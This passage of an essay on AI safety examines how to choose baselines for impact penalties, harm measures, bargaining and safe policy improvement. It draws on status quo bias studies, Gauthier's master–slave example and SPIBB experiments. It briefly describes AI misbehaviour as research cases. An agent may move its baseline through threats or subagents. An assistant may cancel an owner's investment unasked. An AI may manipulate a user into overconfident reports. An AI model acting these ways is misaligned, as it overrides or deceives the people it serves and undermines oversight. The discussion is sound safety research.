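The paper calculates both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot, each equally likely to be anywhere. Past human activity has left the world fairly close to the good spot, and people keep moving it closer, so the baseline value is about 7.8. A path that ignores the two spots is as likely to pass near one as the other, so the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves only 3.9 has lost half of the difference between the two values, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

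This baseline of 7.8 includes 4.1 from the world's starting state and 3.7 from improvements that people would go on to make. An agent that kept the world exactly as it found it would achieve 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic by this definition, but a starting-state penalty encourages this behavior.

The gap between the two values can also be negative. Suppose past activity had left the world near the bad spot and people kept moving it closer. By symmetry, the baseline value would be −7.8, while the orthogonal value would still be 0. An agent that improved the outcome to −2 would then count as fully catastrophic, because −2 is below 0. The paper notes that the definition makes sense only when the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, and calls examples where it is lower "contrived".

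Cases where the status quo is bad may be contrived for a designer whose world has been getting better, but they are less contrived for a slave, whose masters have worked for years to arrange the world against the slave's interests. The definition can't reflect this difference because it measures value only by the designer's preferences.

### Preferring whatever is already there

We can't easily settle whether the present is good by asking people, because their answers depend partly on which option they think is the present one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One decision was how to divide a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. When all four possible splits were presented as new options, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars. When students were told that this was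 the current split, 52% chose it, compared with 16% when they were told that a different split was current.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized the results across questions with two equations. If a share n of people would choose an option when nothing is labeled as the status quo, then

share choosing it as the status quo ≈ 0.17 + 0.83n

share choosing it when something else is the status quo ≈ 0.83n

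Two equally popular options would split about 59 to 41 in favor of whichever was already in place. Unpopular options benefit most in relative terms. An option that would attract 10% when no option is the status quo would attract about 25% as the status quo.

The status quo also affected choices along a continuous scale. Students playing a water commissioner decided how much water a town should get in a drought. They chose an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had allotted 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous allotment was 300,000.

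In another question, students imagined running a firm that could move between an old office and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Those in the newer office wanted an average rent cut of 22.4% to move to the old one. Those in the old office would accept a rent increase equivalent to only 10.1%, measured on the same base, to move to the newer one. This is awkward for Nash's bargaining theory, which treats the disagreement point and the utilities of the possible deals as separate inputs. If a mediator estimated the utilities by asking questions like these, the estimates would depend on each party's current position, so the status quo would affect the result through both inputs.

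No money was at stake in the questionnaire, and the samples for individual questions were often small. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, estimated that the original comparisons had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. They repeated four of the questions online with groups of 311 and 316 Americans. They found the bias again in three, about the safety budget, an investment portfolio and a job offer, but little sign of it in the fourth, about the color of a new car.

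Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car question was different because changing the color is free and the result is certain. Someone considering leaving a job may reasonably worry about moving house or disliking the new colleagues, even if the question mentions neither. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be sensible caution, but probably not all of it, since the costs of switching were insignificant in the investment question.

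Xiao and colleagues describe a 1993 study that found the same pattern in real choices about car insurance in two American states. Pennsylvania drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. New Jersey drivers had to pay extra for the full right, and 20% bought it.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect this bias in ethical arguments. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad overall if a safe drug made everybody slightly more intelligent. We can ask them whether it would also be bad to make everybody slightly less intelligent. If they say yes, they are claiming that human intelligence is already at or near its best level. That could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and they should be able to explain it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status-quo bias.

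The status quo deserves some trust where something has been pushing it towards what we care about, and much less where nothing has. Evolution has adapted our bodies to their current temperature, so a higher or lower one would be bad for us. A thermostat is often at the best setting because somebody in the room has adjusted it. Shah and colleagues' method is based on the same reasoning.

A common reply to the test is that a person can reject changes in both directions without bias, because change itself involves losses. If the present is worth 10, an alternative is worth 12, and switching loses 3, we should stay where we are, and the same can be true of a change in the opposite direction. But this shows only that we shouldn't switch. The alternative is still the better state, so we would be wrong to treat the present as the standard of what is good.

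The double reversal test removes the difficulty of making a change by having the change happen by itself. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence for as long as it remains. Doctors can cancel the effect with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and most people would approve of the therapy. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The question is whether people should then lower intelligence to keep it from rising above its old level.

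Suppose intelligence would rise unless people made an effort to keep it at the old level. If they would not make that effort, it is hard to see why they should have objected to raising intelligence. The costs of change would also count against the status quo in this case, because staying at the old level is what takes effort.

Other objections are about risk. A smarter population might cause unforeseen problems. The double reversal test partly answers this, because people who let intelligence rise are accepting that risk. It doesn't address the risk of the therapy itself, which people accepted because the alternative was brain damage. Someone could, without contradiction, use the therapy after the poisoning, refuse to undo its effect later, and still think it too dangerous to give to healthy people today.

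People also build their lives around existing rules. A worker who has saved for 30 years under one pension system has a complaint if the government suddenly replaces it, even with a system that would have been better from the start. Raising or lowering the retirement age could upset such plans, which is a reason against either change. But it may only be a reason to make the change slowly or to compensate those who lose by it. The strength of the complaint also depends on whether people were entitled to what they expected, and slave owners, for example, were not entitled to keep their slaves.

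### Starting from what force has produced

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist Buchanan imagines people without a government, who spend some of their effort taking things from each other and defending what they have. Eventually nobody gains by fighting harder. Everyone could then be better off by agreeing to disarm, and they measure their gains from the distribution that fighting has produced. Buchanan accepts that if some people are much stronger than others, the agreement could resemble slavery.

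The philosopher Gauthier objected to this starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), with the example of a society of masters and slaves. Coercion is expensive, so both sides could gain if the slaves agreed to serve voluntarily. Suppose a slave working a master's land produces 100. The master spends 30 on guards, gives the slave 20 and keeps 50. If they cooperated freely, they could share the whole 100. If they had nothing to do with each other, each could produce 40. The table applies the split formula to the two baselines.

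| Baseline | Master's fallback | Slave's fallback | Master's share | Slave's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery continues | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| No interaction | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The 65/35 deal leaves both master and slave better off than they were under slavery. But once the guards have gone, the former slave could earn 40 by working alone, which is more than the 35 from the deal. Gauthier argues that the former slave would then have no reason to keep the agreement, since only the old coercion made it look attractive.

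Gauthier therefore adds a condition on the baseline, the proviso. It says that people may not improve their own position by interacting with others in a way that leaves those others worse off than if they had never interacted. Without the master, the slave would have had 40 instead of 20, so the master may not include his gains from slavery in his baseline. The proviso also removes an incentive to enslave people before negotiating, which is the same kind of incentive that threats create.

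One objection is that a master may have no reason to accept the proviso. In our example the master gets 50 either way. If guards cost only 20, slavery would be worth 60 to the master, who would lose 10 by agreeing to an equal split. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people would accept moral constraints, so it is a serious problem for his argument if the strongest people would refuse. Gauthier can answer that the slaves will not willingly cooperate on other terms, but a master with cheap guards doesn't need them to be willing.

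Others object that the proviso demands too little. If I walk past a drowning stranger, the stranger is no worse off than if I had been absent, so I have not violated the proviso. People who can produce almost nothing alone, such as those with severe disabilities, start with almost nothing. The comparison also becomes harder as time passes. After ten generations of slavery, nobody knows what each descendant would have owned without it, and most of them would never have been born.

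Buchanan would reply that any agreement has to start from where people are now, because those who hold power will sign only what makes them better off. He is right about which deals are possible, but this doesn't show that the deals are fair, or that the weaker side will have a reason to keep them once it has a choice.

### Harm compared with a default

Gauthier's proviso depends on what it means to make someone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula for this that compares an action with a default action:

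harm = E[max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))]

They apply it to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so survival rates can't distinguish them. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment, which treatment 1 never does.

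We can calculate the harm of each option for each possible default. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, an option's harm is the probability that a patient dies under it but would have lived under the default. The table assumes that the effects of the two treatments and the patient's chance of natural recovery are independent.

| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
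|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Suppose a patient dies untreated. If the only person nearby was a passerby with no duty to help, the natural default is no treatment, and the passerby did no harm. If a doctor was responsible for the same patient and the guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. That treatment would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the doctor's inaction has a harm of 0.6.

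Vika argues that if someone dies while an AI agent is doing nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact on the world. This makes sense for a robot that, like a passerby, has nothing to do with the person, but not for one that a hospital has put in charge of giving out medicine.

Richens and colleagues also use their harm measure as a penalty, by having an agent maximize U − λ·harm. In one example, an AI assistant manages an investment for its owner. A risk-averse assistant may cancel the investment to protect its owner from market losses that the assistant would not have caused. With the harm penalty and a default of leaving the investment alone, the assistant never lowers the owner's expected return. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default, a slightly lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

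In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default utility, a level of well-being d, rather than a default action, which they think is the wrong comparison. An action harms someone if it leaves them below d and causes them to have a worse outcome than an alternative action would have. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the baseline is the default action of following the guidelines, the harm is zero, although the drug clearly harmed the patient. If d is the patient's ordinary health, the reaction counts as harm.

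Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a judgment of what the doctor should have done. To find out whether the drug itself hurt the patient, we should compare it with no drug.

Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample to the default utility. A thief steals money from Bob, and a kind colleague then gives Bob the same amount, so Bob ends up with what he had before. If d is set at what he had before, he is not below it, so by this measure the theft didn't harm him. They avoid this result by holding the gift fixed when they imagine the world without the theft.

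Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extended their definition to amounts of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), where they compare an action with all the alternatives instead of one default. Treatment 1 can then count as harmful, because some of the patients who die after receiving treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues find this odd, since doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful.

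Neither group claims to know how to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a scanning system that is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this with survival after surgery and says the hospital did harm. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, and denies doing harm. The definition makes clear that they disagree about the default, but it doesn't settle who is right.

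Custom seems to set the right default in some cases, but not in all. Beckers and colleagues think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. If custom always set the default, though, a master who had never paid a slave would do no harm by withholding wages for another day. Beckers and colleagues aren't committed to that conclusion, because they let many other considerations affect the default, but they give no general rule for weighing them.

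## Tests and methods for choosing a baseline

No general rule picks the right baseline, but the known failures suggest five tests for any candidate:

- Would it really happen by default? If not, an agent may interfere with events it didn't cause, like the robot that took the diner's sushi.
- Can a party or the agent shift it to its own advantage? If so, they have a reason to put effort into moving the zero, for example by making threats or building subagents.
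- Is it acceptable if the optimizer simply stays there? A heavy penalty or a failed negotiation can end at the baseline, and for a car on a highway that means a crash.
- Does it stay consistent over time? If the baseline follows the agent, a series of small steps can lead somewhere that a comparison with the start would have ruled out.
- Can someone compute it? If not, the designer has to use an estimate, which may fail the other tests.

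The table gives a rough verdict on the main candidates.

| Candidate | Real default | Hard to shift | Acceptable to stay at | Consistent | Computable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | no | once fixed | if the present is good | yes | yes |
| Initial inaction | yes | yes | depends on the task | yes | needs a model of the world without the agent |
| Stepwise inaction | for one step | no | depends on the task | no | needs a short-range model |
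| Threat-game equilibrium | only with commitment | no | no | only with commitment | for two parties with money |
| Equilibrium fallback | yes | mostly | sometimes | if there is only one | yes |
| Random dictator | no | no | disputed | depends on how decisions are grouped | unless options tie |
| Fixed reference policy | yes | yes | if the model is safe | yes | yes |
| Reset reference policy | yes | partly | if it has no bad habits | no | yes |
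| Cautious policy | only if someone would use it | yes | yes | yes | at a cost |
| Human takes over | yes | unless the agent can influence the person | if the person is competent | mostly | by asking |

The fixed reference policy comes closest to passing the tests, because a developer can store and run it. Someone still has to check that the earlier model behaved well.

Some of the tests conflict, because what would really happen is often not acceptable. A commenter asked Vika whether an impact measure should take into account how good the baseline is, so that an agent would depart from a bad default and protect a good one. Vika replied that specifying what *should* happen usually takes human input for each environment, and impact measures are meant to avoid needing that input.

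In negotiations, it is hard to make a baseline both realistic and resistant to manipulation. If a party has committed itself to a threat, an accurate forecast of what happens if there is no deal includes that threat, so the party benefits from having made the commitment. Leaving the threat out removes the benefit but makes the forecast false. A baseline fixed long ago is hard to manipulate, but it describes the current default less accurately each year.

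Realism can also make a baseline harder to compute. With initial inaction, for example, the agent has to keep track of time. To avoid this, Vika suggests drawing one state at random from a predicted trajectory in which the agent does nothing, and using that state as the baseline throughout. Another option is to apply a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction. That requires a full model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

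### A floor instead of a center

Impact penalties and KL penalties increase with distance from the baseline, so they penalize every departure, even an improvement. A floor requires only that the result be at least as good as the baseline. Suppose the baseline is worth 10, a small change 1 unit away is worth 13, and a large change 6 units away is worth 20. With a penalty of λ = 2 per unit, the scores are 10, 11 and 8, so the small change scores highest. A floor at 10 permits both changes, so the large one is chosen because it is worth more.

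*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the value of a world with no agent as this kind of threshold. It notes that theorists often compare an agent with the best possible policy, a comparison that doesn't distinguish an agent that does harm from one that merely does less good than it could.

However, a floor is only as reliable as the measure of value it uses. If a robot's reward leaves out vases, the robot can break one and still be above the floor. A penalty on departures from the baseline gives some protection against such omissions, while a floor protects mainly against mistakes about how the world will respond. A designer who is unsure about both the reward and the world's response may need both a penalty and a floor.

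Researchers in reinforcement learning call the search for such a policy safe policy improvement. They start with a baseline policy π_b, such as a hospital's current treatment guidelines, and a fixed set of records of what happened under it. The new policy π must satisfy

Pr[V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here V is the expected total reward, ζ is the loss the designer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger loss.

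### The worst gain over the baseline

One common way to test a new policy is to compare its worst plausible result with the baseline's best plausible result. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this test can reject a policy that is certain to be better. Suppose the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline at a step whose payoffs are known, and then an uncertain event adds or subtracts 10 under either policy. The new policy earns −9 or 11, and the baseline earns −10 or 10. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in both cases.

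Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies in the same possible world, and choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain:

max_π min_ξ [V(π, ξ) − V(π_b, ξ)]

Each ξ is a way the world might work that is consistent with the data. Keeping the baseline always scores zero, so the best score can't be negative. If the true world is among those considered, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

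The best choice may be to pick between actions at random. Suppose action 1 gains 1 over the baseline in one possible world and 0 in another, while action 2 gains 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an average gain of 1/2 in either world.

The exact problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always solves it. Petrik and colleagues approximate it by assuming that the model is accurate for the baseline's own actions. In a simulation of customers using a website, this did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. Trusting the estimated model completely could make the system perform much worse than the baseline.

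### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the approximation gives no protection when the baseline sometimes tries every action, because it then assumes that the model has no errors. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those that meet the threshold.

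Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The records contain 400 uses of A, 200 of B and 3 of C, and the actions' estimated values are 1, 2 and 10. An ordinary learner would always choose C because of three lucky results. With a threshold of 10 uses, SPIBB leaves C at 20% and gives B the remaining 80%.

If C looked terrible instead, SPIBB would still choose it 20% of the time. A variant can choose poorly tested actions less often than the baseline does, but not more often. This variant lacks the formal guarantee but usually did better in experiments.

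Laroche and colleagues tested the methods in a 25-square gridworld with four actions, where the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy scores 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times with random datasets and averaged the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets, because the baseline rarely took some actions. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline in the worst runs. Another method, which maximized the worst-case reward without measuring gains over the baseline, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal.

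The formal guarantee requires far more data than these experiments used. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence in this gridworld would take about 8 million observations of every action in every square. With a threshold of 20, which worked well in the tests, the proven limit on the loss is above 100, even though no policy can earn more than 1. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical settings therefore comes from experiments.

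How SPIBB compares with ordinary learning also depends on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated environments with a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and did better than SPIBB, which was too cautious until it had more data. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data requirement by pooling observations of events that share an unknown probability. If a robot is equally likely to slip on every icy square, a slip on one square is evidence about all of them. The paper also removes actions that cannot be part of the best policy. Together, these steps cut the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude, but the designer has to know which probabilities are shared. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding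 for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data needed for a guarantee as substantial.

A similar approach works for one-off decisions about many people. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learned rule abstain in uncertain cases, which the baseline policy then decides. The method adopts the combined rule only if it can show an improvement with high confidence. In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, it kept the error rate at or below the 5% target.

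Developers can also apply a floor repeatedly during training. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove in *Deep SPI* that keeping each update within a certain neighborhood of the current policy steadily improves performance. Their algorithm matched or outperformed strong methods, including PPO, on an Atari benchmark.

A moving floor doesn't cause the drift that a moving center does. If each policy is at least as good as the last, the final one is at least as good as the first. But if each round permits a loss of 0.01, twenty rounds permit a total loss of 0.2. If each round also has a 5% chance of failing, adding those chances over twenty rounds gives an upper bound of 100% on the chance that at least one fails, so there is no guarantee for the whole series.

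### A competent default

If doing nothing is dangerous, the designer can use an expert-written policy as the baseline, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, or Turner's simple trained policy, which would save some of the experts' time. Turner noted in the discussion of Vika's post that the penalty would then become a way of improving on the simple policy. Using the trained policy assumes that it also behaves well in rare emergencies, which its training may not have included.

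Sometimes a learned policy is riskier than doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or use a policy that works well in familiar situations. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. If the policy earns 1 in the most familiar case and its reward falls by at most 0.5 per unit of distance from that case, the agent can use it up to a distance of 2 without doing worse than abstaining.

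Some caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always tries the policy first can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can do well, because the policy might earn 1 or cause a disaster, and the agent can't find out which without trying it. The proposed algorithm acts only in a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops where the evidence shows harm. Its average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks to zero over time, although the proven rate is slow when situations differ in many ways.

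Another default is to hand the decision to a person. In March 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should, on average, leave its user no worse off than if the user had handled things alone. An AI that always hands over control satisfies this but is useless, so the aim is for the AI to hand over less control as it learns.

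*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes a setup in which the AI and the person share the same actions, such as pressing keys on one keyboard. At each step, the AI either acts or lets the person act. In an earlier version of the idea, the person must never make an irreversible mistake and must sometimes choose the best action. The AI can then learn which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones itself.

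Kosoy's 2021 scheme also asks the user to keep reporting how likely they are to succeed or fail by various dates if they continue alone. The AI looks for short plans that will improve these reports. Because it might improve them by making the user overconfident, it works like a quantilizer and stays close to what the user would probably do. If the user would corrupt their own reports in at most one of every 1,000 short periods, an AI that samples from the best tenth of the user's likely behavior would corrupt them in at most one of every 100. A commenter objects that the scheme still relies on the user to estimate their chances accurately.

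In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that when an agent asks a human mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, both its average shortfall from the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help shrink to zero over time. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, may never see the same state twice, and cannot start again after a mistake. However, it must be able to tell how similar two situations are.

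The mentor doesn't need to be perfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor. Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can do better than an imperfect mentor if the mentor acts safely and sometimes chooses the best action. The proof assumes that the number of states and the number of possible explanations of the world are both finite.

Learning from a mentor may also take a very long time. The main term in Plaut and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of ways in which situations can differ. Halving that term takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10. Real agents might learn faster than the bound implies, but a mentor has to be available to answer while they learn. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed AI system can have a human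 supervisor.

### Using several baselines at once

When people disagree about the baseline, they can measure each option's gains from several baselines and choose the option whose worst gain, or average gain, is largest. For a single party, the method doesn't affect how the options rank if each baseline has a known value and gains are simple differences, because the worst gain is then always the gain over the baseline with the highest value. The method matters if there are several parties, or if a baseline's value depends on unknown facts.

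Suppose a union and a company are dividing 100. They could start from what each side would receive during a strike, what each received under last year's contract, or what each could earn without the other. The same split formula gives a different deal for each starting point.

| Baseline | Union's fallback | Company's fallback | Union's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
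| Last year's contract | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| No relationship | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Largest worst gain | | | 55 | 45 |
| Average of the three | | | 53.3 | 46.7 |

The worst gain is the smallest gain that either side gets over any of the baselines. At 55/45, the worst gain is 5 for both sides, because the union gets 5 more than under last year's contract and the company gets 5 more than it could earn alone. Any other split would lower one of these gains. The rule is therefore the same as bargaining from the single point (50, 40), which gives each side its best fallback.

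This gives both sides a reason to argue for new baselines. Suppose the company adds an earlier contract that gave the union 10 and the company 55. The combined fallback becomes (50, 55), and the union's share drops from 55 to 47.5. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, since the union's average share also drops, from 53.3 to 46.9. Listing the same baseline twice also changes the average.

The new baseline also makes the rule too cautious. The favorite fallbacks now add up to 105, so every split leaves someone below one of the baselines. If the parties refused any deal with a negative worst gain, they would end up on strike, although an even split would leave the union 30 and the company 40 better off than a strike would.

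Medical decisions can have the same problem. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that a rule that maximizes the worst-case gain over a baseline keeps that baseline whenever the treatment could either help or harm. Suppose a treatment might add 20 points to a patient's health or subtract 1. If the baseline is no treatment, the rule rejects the treatment to avoid losing 1 point. If patients already receive the treatment, the rule continues it on the same evidence to avoid losing 20.

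Using every available option as a baseline removes this dependence. Treating the patient can then fall short of the alternative by at most 1, while not treating can fall short by 20, so the doctor should treat. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret. But the result can depend on which options are listed. The table adds a new drug and covers only the two extreme cases.

| Option | If the treatment helps | If the treatment harms | Largest shortfall |
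|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 20 | −1 | 31 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| New drug | −15 | 30 | 35 |

The rule now favors no treatment. The new drug is the worst of the three by this measure, but adding it changed the choice between the other two.

A single agent can sometimes meet several baselines more easily than two parties can. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) studies how to find a policy that is at least as good as each of several expert policies. It sets the baseline in each state to the value of whichever expert does best from there, rather than choosing an expert at random, which can fail because some may be bad. The agent can reach this combined baseline by following different experts in different states, whereas the union and the company can't both have their preferred fallbacks when the two add up to more than 100.

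For language models, *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) averages the KL penalties from several reference policies. As with the blend of an old and a new reference, this is equivalent to using a single reference, a weighted geometric average of the originals. If one reference gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and another gives it 0.001% of the time, an equally weighted blend gives it about 0.1% of the time, much less than the simple average of 5%. The averaged penalty therefore favors the more cautious reference. But it would also reduce a helpful answer with the same two probabilities to about 0.1%, and adding a second cautious reference would reduce that answer to about 0.02%.
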